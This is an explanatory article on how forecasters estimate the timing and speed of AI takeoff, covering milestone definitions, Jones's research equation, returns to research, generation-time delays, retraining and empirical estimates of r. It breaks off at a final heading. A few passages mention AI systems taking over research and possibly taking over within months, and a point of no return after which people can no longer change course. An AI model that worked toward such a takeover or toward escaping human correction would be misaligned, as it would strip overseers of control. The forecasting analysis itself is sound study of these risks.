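# How forecasters derive and test claims that AI takeoff will be short and decisive

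## What does the claim of a short decisive window say?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does AI research about as well as people do to AI that vastly exceeds human ability. Its speed is measured in calendar time, and some forecasters expect it to take between a few months and a few years. They argue that AI systems will do a growing share of the work of building better AI, that each improvement will speed up the next, and that people will find the outcome hard to undo. A short decisive window is a period of this kind that begins when AI drives most AI research, includes a large jump in capabilities, and largely determines what happens afterward.

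*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, brought the idea to a wide audience. It is a scenario about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. The title gave the year they thought most likely, but their medians, the years by which they saw even odds, were somewhat later.

### Start, length and decisiveness

The claim combines three statements that can be true or false separately. The first is a timeline, a forecast of when a given AI milestone will arrive, which dates the window's start. The second is about takeoff speed, which determines how long the window lasts. The third is about decisiveness, or how much people can still change afterwards. A window might open in 2027 but last fifteen years because research runs short of computing power, or it might open in 2045 and last six months. It might also be early and short but settle little, if companies a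 few months behind the leader catch up and governments keep the means to intervene.

Forecasters who publish numbers estimate when takeoff will start separately from how long it will last. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the post introducing the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, Lifland gave mid-2032 as a median timeline, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Yet Lifland also gave a 60% chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than three years, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one. In the simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, doubted this link and suspected that a late start might bring an extremely fast takeoff, since vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

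None of those numbers measures decisiveness. A date for superhuman AI does not by itself establish when the outcome becomes irreversible. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the point at which AI takes over AI research separately from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. Speed may well contribute to that loss. For instance, the philosopher Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that bigger jumps between releases would leave society less chance to learn from the harms of weaker systems.

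### The milestones

"When will it happen?" has as many answers as there are events to wait for. The AI Futures Project uses five milestones, in this order:

Automated Coder → Superhuman AI Researcher → Superintelligent AI Researcher → Top-Expert-Dominating AI → artificial superintelligence

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the model makes this precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human coders of a leading AI project | With 5% of the project's computing power, it matches the project's human coders working without AI |
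| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of AI research, so that the project no longer needs human researchers | With 1% of the computing power, it matches the judgement of a research staff all as skilled as the project's best researcher; it is also an Automated Coder |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Far outdo the best human researcher | Its lead over the project's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
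| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given three months and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

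The thresholds for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher compare AI alone with people alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define the coding threshold as the point when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company might still get more from engineers and AI together than from AI alone, so it could reach the threshold without laying anyone off.

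A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A project that automates research taste as well as coding can both run experiments faster and choose better ones.

The later part of the forecast is less certain because the model tracks ability at AI research and converts this into general ability only very roughly. An AI could outperform every human researcher and still do some office jobs badly for a while.

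A forecast of takeoff's length also depends on which start and end points the forecaster chooses, so "a three-year takeoff" would cover a different period under each of the following definitions. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* runs from a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply, to wildly superhuman AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start from AI near human level and stop at AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. The researcher Tom Davidson has measured from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

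### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and uses some of them to run AI systems that do research by writing code, proposing experiments and interpreting the results. Some of this work raises software efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computing power provides. If the systems find a method that halves the computation each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many systems, which then look for the next such method.

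AI adds research labour, the labour improves the software, and the better software adds more labour. Ord defines the amount of AI labour as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so doubling efficiency doubles the labour without new chips. If progress accelerates in this way without needing more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Ord objects to calling this simple version an "intelligence explosion", because it multiplies AI workers without making any of them more intelligent. It is an explosion of efficiency, or of labour. Developers could also use the labour to make each system more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more effective, so Ord regards the efficiency version as something of a lower bound.

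A loop does not guarantee an explosion, because discoveries tend to get harder and researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as labour to think of them. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence arrives only once more computing power is available. In the fastest runs, better research taste alone is usually enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. By then, better coding matters less and less because the wait to run experiments has become the constraint.

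Not much happens, either, while AI supplies only a small share of the labour. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster when its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. That changes at what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. The short decisive window opens at roughly this point.

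The loop is commonly called "recursive self-improvement", but that term covers far more than the window does. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon peter out. A company can therefore truthfully report that recursive self-improvement has begun years before any window opens, or without one ever opening.

### Three speed-ups

Once AI contributes to research, forecasters can measure how much faster progress has become in at least three ways. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. The speed-up of software progress is how much faster software efficiency grows. Acceleration is the current pace of overall capability progress divided by its earlier pace. For a given amount of help from AI, labour uplift is normally the largest of the three and acceleration the smallest.

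A measurement from 2026 shows how far apart they can be. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had advanced about twice as fast over the preceding year as in the year before. METR had deep access to the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) what would have to be true inside Anthropic for AI to double the overall pace.

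The calculation starts from effective compute, a common measure of overall progress, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each had contributed one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress must triple. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, its progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

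Labour must rise by a larger factor than software progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI labour does not supply. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra allows for several months of this and arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10 times.

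Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. The agreement is weak support, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The ordering is more reliable than the figures because it depends only on labour being one input among several.

Cotra uses "a tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do ten days of work in one, as if they thought, read and typed ten times faster. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because large teams duplicate effort and have to coordinate. In the AI Futures Model, making coders ten times faster is worth about as much as having a hundred times as many of them.

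A reader who confuses researchers' productivity with the pace of AI progress may hear that AI has made researchers ten times as productive and wrongly conclude that AI is improving ten times as fast. The same reader, told that the pace has doubled, may assume that researchers are only twice as productive and greatly underestimate how much of the work AI is doing.

### Origins of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) made an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's reasoning implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly.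 It also starts with a machine already beyond all human ability, whereas present forecasters expect the self-improvement to begin earlier, with AI that takes over research piece by piece.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took up Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the explosion as a question about growth from reinvestment, or how much more cognitive ability a system gains by putting its existing ability into improving itself. Bostrom's book divided takeoffs by duration into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). In Bostrom's account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by how strongly the problem resists effort. Bostrom expected effort to surge after crossover and thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6* finds this unpersuasive and treats the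 quick move from human-level AI to crossover as the most contestable step. The window that forecasters debate in 2026 is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

In a later dispute over how AI capability would grow, Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump by a single project, while *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued for continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build slightly worse general AI first, and it would already have a large effect. He thought the best argument for an abrupt jump was the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, but gave it little weight because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers would be aiming for usefulness.

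Christiano also proposed a test. If the continuous view is right, world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The disagreement was one of degree, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

People called Christiano's view "slow takeoff", a label that has caused confusion since. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson's forecast was continuous in this sense. It had AI going from 20% to 100% of human jobs in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a continuous takeoff may even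 finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful AI would already be feeding back into AI development at the earlier stages. Evidence that progress is smooth is therefore not evidence that the window will be long.

### The range of forecasts at the end of 2026

Published forecasts at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to the next century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation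 RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that prediction markets and compute-based models centred on the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

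## How does a feedback loop imply a short window?

Feedback loops are common in technology, and most never cause a takeoff. Better computer chips, for instance, run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. A loop produces a short window only if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. Forecasters derive this condition from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general.

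### From research labour to growth

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for the production of ideas. Let A be the quality of a technology, here AI software, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then A rises at the speed

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. If λ is smaller, the speed less than doubles, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

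growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

As A rises, the growth rate falls unless labour rises too. If β is 1 and the number of staff is fixed, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown exponentially.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Labour then doubles whenever software efficiency does, so L = kA. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

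growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Better software now has two opposite effects. It enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate with exponent λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate with exponent β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Forecasters usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. For software to grow at a steady rate, A^β has to rise in proportion to L^λ, so each doubling of research labour L yields λ/β doublings of software quality A. If r is above 1, doubling the workforce more than doubles software quality, which in turn more than doubles the workforce.

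### A worked example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 0.76 times as long as the last.

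Suppose that software starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Because the rate rises along the way, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. The second takes 3.0 months and the third 2.3. The tenth doubling ends after 15.5 months, by which time software is about a thousand times better than at the start, and the next ten doublings together take about one month. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, because a series in which each term is 0.76 times the last has a finite sum:

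4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2) ≈ 16.65 months

Chan and colleagues calculate slightly differently, letting the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. By this method the equation reaches infinity after 19 months.

The length of the window depends on the initial doubling time as well as r. With these exponents, it is always about 3.7 times that doubling time. The 4.5-month doubling time is an estimate of recent software progress, before full automation. If partial automation had already cut the doubling time to one month, the equation would reach infinity in about 3.7 months.

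The value of λ has the opposite effect. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, whereas λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's law. With λ at 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72 and the date would be later, at about 23 months.

The table varies λ while keeping β at 1.01 and the initial growth rate unchanged.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
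|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 15.5 months | Infinite after 16.65 months |
| 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 43 months | Infinite after 54 years |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45 months | Exponential |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 47 months | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 97 months | Growth keeps slowing |

Software eventually reaches infinity if r is 1.01 but never does if r is 0.99. Yet the two paths reach a thousandfold improvement only about three months apart. Passing the threshold of 1 therefore does little to shorten the window unless r is well above it. With r just below 1, software would still improve a thousandfold in under four years.

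Real research also advances in separate steps at unpredictable times. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced the equation's smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, and found that the threshold stays at r = 1 but the date varies. In 90% of cases, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months if each idea improves software by 1%, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each idea doubles software quality.

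Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible dates much further. Li and colleagues drew r from an illustrative distribution that matches one published 90% interval, 0.73 to 2.09. r exceeded 1 in 74% of draws. Among those draws, the median date was about 17 months away, but 15% had dates more than five years away, because values of r barely above 1 take a long time to have any effect.

### What the infinity means

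Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation breaks down, and nobody in this debate seems to expect infinitely good software. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, hardware can run only so fast, and physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on technologies that grow by a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example.

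People have taken a date like this too literally before. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar kind of curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date, which has now passed.

Ord argues that a model that reaches infinity can still be useful, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve very well. Its usefulness depends on how much room there is for improvement before another factor limits it. In the worked example, software is a million times better than at the start about two days before the equation reaches infinity. If the ceiling were higher than that, the equation could be accurate until the last hours of the period. If the ceiling were at ten times the starting quality, improvement would end after about ten months, and progress would never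 have been more than about 2.5 times as fast as at the start.

Ord says the ceiling could come from the limits of intelligence itself, of silicon chips, of neural networks as a type of algorithm, or of the available training data. A run might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Anyone who assumes an intelligence explosion ends in something close to perfect reasoning overlooks these possibilities.

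### Faster than exponential, with no end date

Ord's main objections concern the finite date itself. He also uses r, but for the whole exponent on A in dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio λ/β both pass 1 when λ equals β. In the worked example both are about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 and Ord's exponent would be 1.2.

The first objection is that the finite date depends on the form of the equation. Economists usually assume that the speed of progress is some power of A. Under that assumption, growth is faster than exponential when the exponent is above 1, and A then always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord considers a more general rule, dA/dt = f(A). A small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time to reach infinity is the sum of these times. The date is finite only if that sum is finite.

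If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level of A rises with log(log A), which also has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. Its logarithm grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubled every year, software quality could go from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third, and so on for as long as the rule held.

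Such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as that number grew, by picking up ideas from the others. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case. Any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily prevent growth from staying in the range that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite at a finite date.

Accelerating growth does not by itself imply that growth will become infinite at a finite date, although it does in the standard equation. Suppose a company reports monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it will still be finite in every month.

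### Generation time

The second objection is more damaging, because it applies to any real feedback loop. The standard equation assumes that every tiny improvement in software immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time.

He compares the feedback loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. These steps are too short to matter in audio feedback, but the equivalent steps in AI research can last months.

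If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become. For A to become infinite by a finite date, infinitely many turns must fit into a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Turns of 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two months, but turns of 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, so A is still finite at every date, even if the gain per turn is enormous.

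If the turns of the loop shorten fast enough, growth can become infinite in a finite time even if the gain per turn stays constant or declines, provided that the total keeps growing without limit. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and computing speed doubles in two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, computing speed would become infinite after four years.

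Doubling time can shrink while generation time, the length of each turn of the loop, stays the same. Suppose that each turn takes three months and that software improves by a factor of 2 in the first turn, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then to 0.75 and then to about 0.4, and it will approach zero if the pattern continues. But each generation still takes three months, so there is no finite date at which the improvement becomes infinite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on recursive self-improvement, similarly notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

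Ord doubts that generation times can fall near zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but he expects these to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to yield gains, and a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the loop from human to machine speed, then settle into fast exponential growth before leveling off. This assumes that each turn of the loop improves software by the same percentage.

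Li and colleagues put a fixed delay into the growth equation and allow the gain per turn to grow. In their version, an improvement joins the research workforce only after D months, while ideas get harder to find straight away:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t−D)]^λ

Writing B for A^β simplifies this to dB/dt = C · B(t−D)^r, where C is a constant. Over any period of D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from the previous period. Those values are finite, so B gains a finite amount, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. B therefore stays finite at every date, for every value of r and any fixed delay, however short.

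The proof requires all feedback to pass through the delay D, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements help immediately. It also assumes that D stays fixed, but a company might use AI to shorten it.

### Whether the delay makes the window long

Growth can still be fast even if A never reaches infinity in finite time. In the delayed model with r above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every D months. With a three-month delay and the r of the worked example, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. This is exponential growth in the logarithm of A, as in the A log A case.

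The three-month delay matters more in the early stages. With the worked example's numbers, and assuming that software quality was constant beforehand, the delayed equation gives a thousandfold gain after about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months if feedback is instantaneous. The next thousandfold gain takes less than another year. The delay therefore roughly doubles the window but does not prevent a takeoff. Someone who expected a takeoff of about a year should lengthen the forecast considerably, while someone who expected three years has less reason to change it.

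Ord does not treat his result as reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but the world would still get a decade of human-speed progress every year.

The most obvious practical delay is retraining. Developers can apply some improvements to an existing model, but others require training a new model from scratch, which can take three months or more. The research organisation Forethought (2025) estimated the effect of retraining in two ways in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which it calls a rough research note.

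The first estimate assumes that developers shorten training runs as progress speeds up. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, developers can train a better model in the same time or, if enough of the training can run in parallel, an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

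The penalty is larger when acceleration is faster. In the worked example above, the pace doubles after only 2.6 doublings of software, so one extra doubling would slow the acceleration by about 40%. In Forethought's most aggressive scenario, the number of extra doublings rises from one to two.

The second estimate is a toy simulation in which full automation arrives while training runs still take 100 days. By then, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. If three doublings of software double the pace of progress, software reaches infinity in about 5 months when improvements apply instantly, and in about 16 months when they require retraining. The time with retraining falls to about 10 months if training runs have already shortened to 30 days when full automation arrives.

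Even the version with retraining reaches infinity, because the simulated developer trains the same model continuously. A better algorithm starts to help as soon as someone finds it, and the apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues comes from this lack of a fixed delay.

The two estimates differ mainly in how suddenly automation arrives. If AI takes over research gradually, developers will have time and reason to shorten their training runs beforehand. If it takes over abruptly, the first window starts with training runs of about the present length, and Forethought considers it unlikely to end within ten months unless there are large gains from methods that don't require training a new model, such as further training of an existing one, better tools or lower running costs. Chan and colleagues list further training of existing models as a possible way around the delay, but say it is unclear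 how far it can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

### More researchers or better ones

Jones's law leads to an explosion if we assume that AI labour is proportional to A. This assumption is easiest to defend if A measures how efficiently a model runs, which is why Ord calls the result an explosion of labour.

Chan and colleagues also consider improvements in training efficiency, which give a developer a more capable model for the same computing power. To keep the equation, they have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could overstate or understate the value of gains in capability. It may understate it if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

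In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output on them per unit of computing power.

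An explosion then requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but research as a whole waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same number of AI workers has to cover them all. Tadepalli's two conditions are

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ (mu) percent. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The easier this is, the less the remaining human tasks hold up progress. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short on the other.

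Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a return, and the condition holds if that return exceeds 1. Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and a capability return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency return is the r of the standard equation, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

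Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from historical data. The comparison between the two returns is more robust, with the return to efficiency lower in 80% of draws. On this evidence, AI's range of research skills is growing fast enough to sustain a takeoff, but the supply of AI labour may not be.

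The model does not fully separate quality from quantity. Within a single task, if an answer improves while its cost stays the same, Tadepalli counts the improvement as a gain in efficiency. This means that many poor attempts can still replace one good one. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

Efficiency could also grow without a matching increase in intelligence. Ord points out that some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI's error rate on some kind of task falls to zero, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test. Similarly, much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with automatically checkable answers, and Ord notes that even unlimited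 effective compute might not make current systems good at work whose quality is hard to score.

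## Are the returns to AI research high enough, or will computing power run short?

In the growth equation, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most published estimates for AI are somewhat above 1, but nearly all have ranges that include values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, not from a period with a fixed stock of chips.

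### Estimating r from past research

Economists can estimate r before AI automates anything by measuring how much progress extra effort brought in past human research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

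Most current estimates build on work that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published in 2024 with the research organisation Epoch AI. For image recognition, they measured output by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, which halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured input by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report the result as a median r of 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI, since the chess programs and logic solvers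 mostly don't use deep learning.

In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also estimated r for image recognition that year. The table lists the main results, most of them from Tadepalli's compilation.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of r | Range |
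|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
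| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | None given | 1–4 |

Eth and Davidson reach their range by judgement, adjusting the image recognition figure upward. They reason that r might double because fine-tuning and better tools around a model add to the gains from better training algorithms, and might double again because of new capabilities that efficiency data don't measure. As a rough check, they compare the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year on large problems, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they say to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

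Historical data are better evidence for the ratio of λ to β than for either value separately. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, the growth equation fits equally well with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages that Chan and colleagues use, or with both values halved. Halving them leaves the ratio, r, at 1.39, but each doubling of software then takes 0.87 times as long as the last instead of 0.76 times. The data are therefore better evidence on whether growth would accelerate than on how quickly. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

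### Why the estimates are uncertain

The estimate of research effort depends heavily on whom it counts. Tadepalli counts staff at leading AI companies, whose numbers have multiplied by about 2.4 each year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Using the 23% figure with the same efficiency data would give an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07.

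Neither count is clearly right. Companies draw on ideas from elsewhere, so counting only their own staff leaves out some of the effort behind their progress. Ho and Whitfill's example is the residual connection, a shortcut between the layers of a neural network, which came to language models from image recognition. But counting every AI researcher includes many people whose work never helped language models. Because r depends on the growth rate of effort, a miscount matters only if the number of people left out has grown at a different rate from the number counted.

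Estimates of software progress differ even more. Tadepalli combines four of them:

- The computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year.
- The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved every 8.4 months.
- The equivalent figure for image recognition has halved every nine months.
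- Language model improvements that help equally at every scale amount to a factor of only 2.6 over the eleven years to 2023.

Dividing each rate by the growth in company staff gives values for r of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. Tadepalli gives the first measure half the weight because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The other three measures share the rest equally. But the first measure is based on the prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas the staff figures start in late 2022.

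Whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion depends largely on the rate of efficiency progress, which is uncertain. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The share of simulation runs that produce an explosion ranges from zero in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates to 85% in the fastest fifth.

The fourth measure is so low because most historical gains in training efficiency depended on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old language model designs with and without particular innovations and projected the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a gain of about 6,930 times, of which 2,700 times came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helps a great deal in large runs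 but little in small ones.

The contributions of labour and computing power are therefore hard to separate. An estimate that attributes all progress to researchers includes gains that appeared only because training runs were growing. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upward, so that r would be lower than its historical value if the stock of chips were fixed. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting the computing power that companies use for research as an input, weighted at about two thirds to match its share of research spending. The combined input grows faster than staff alone, at 1.15 a year rather than 0.86 in logarithmic terms, which lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.80.

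Correcting other omissions would raise estimates of r. Most estimates count only gains in the first stage of training and leave out later training and better tools. Treating an improvement in AI researchers' quality as an increase in their number may also understate r. Nobody has measured these corrections well enough to say whether they outweigh the bias from growing computing power.

### Acceleration before full automation

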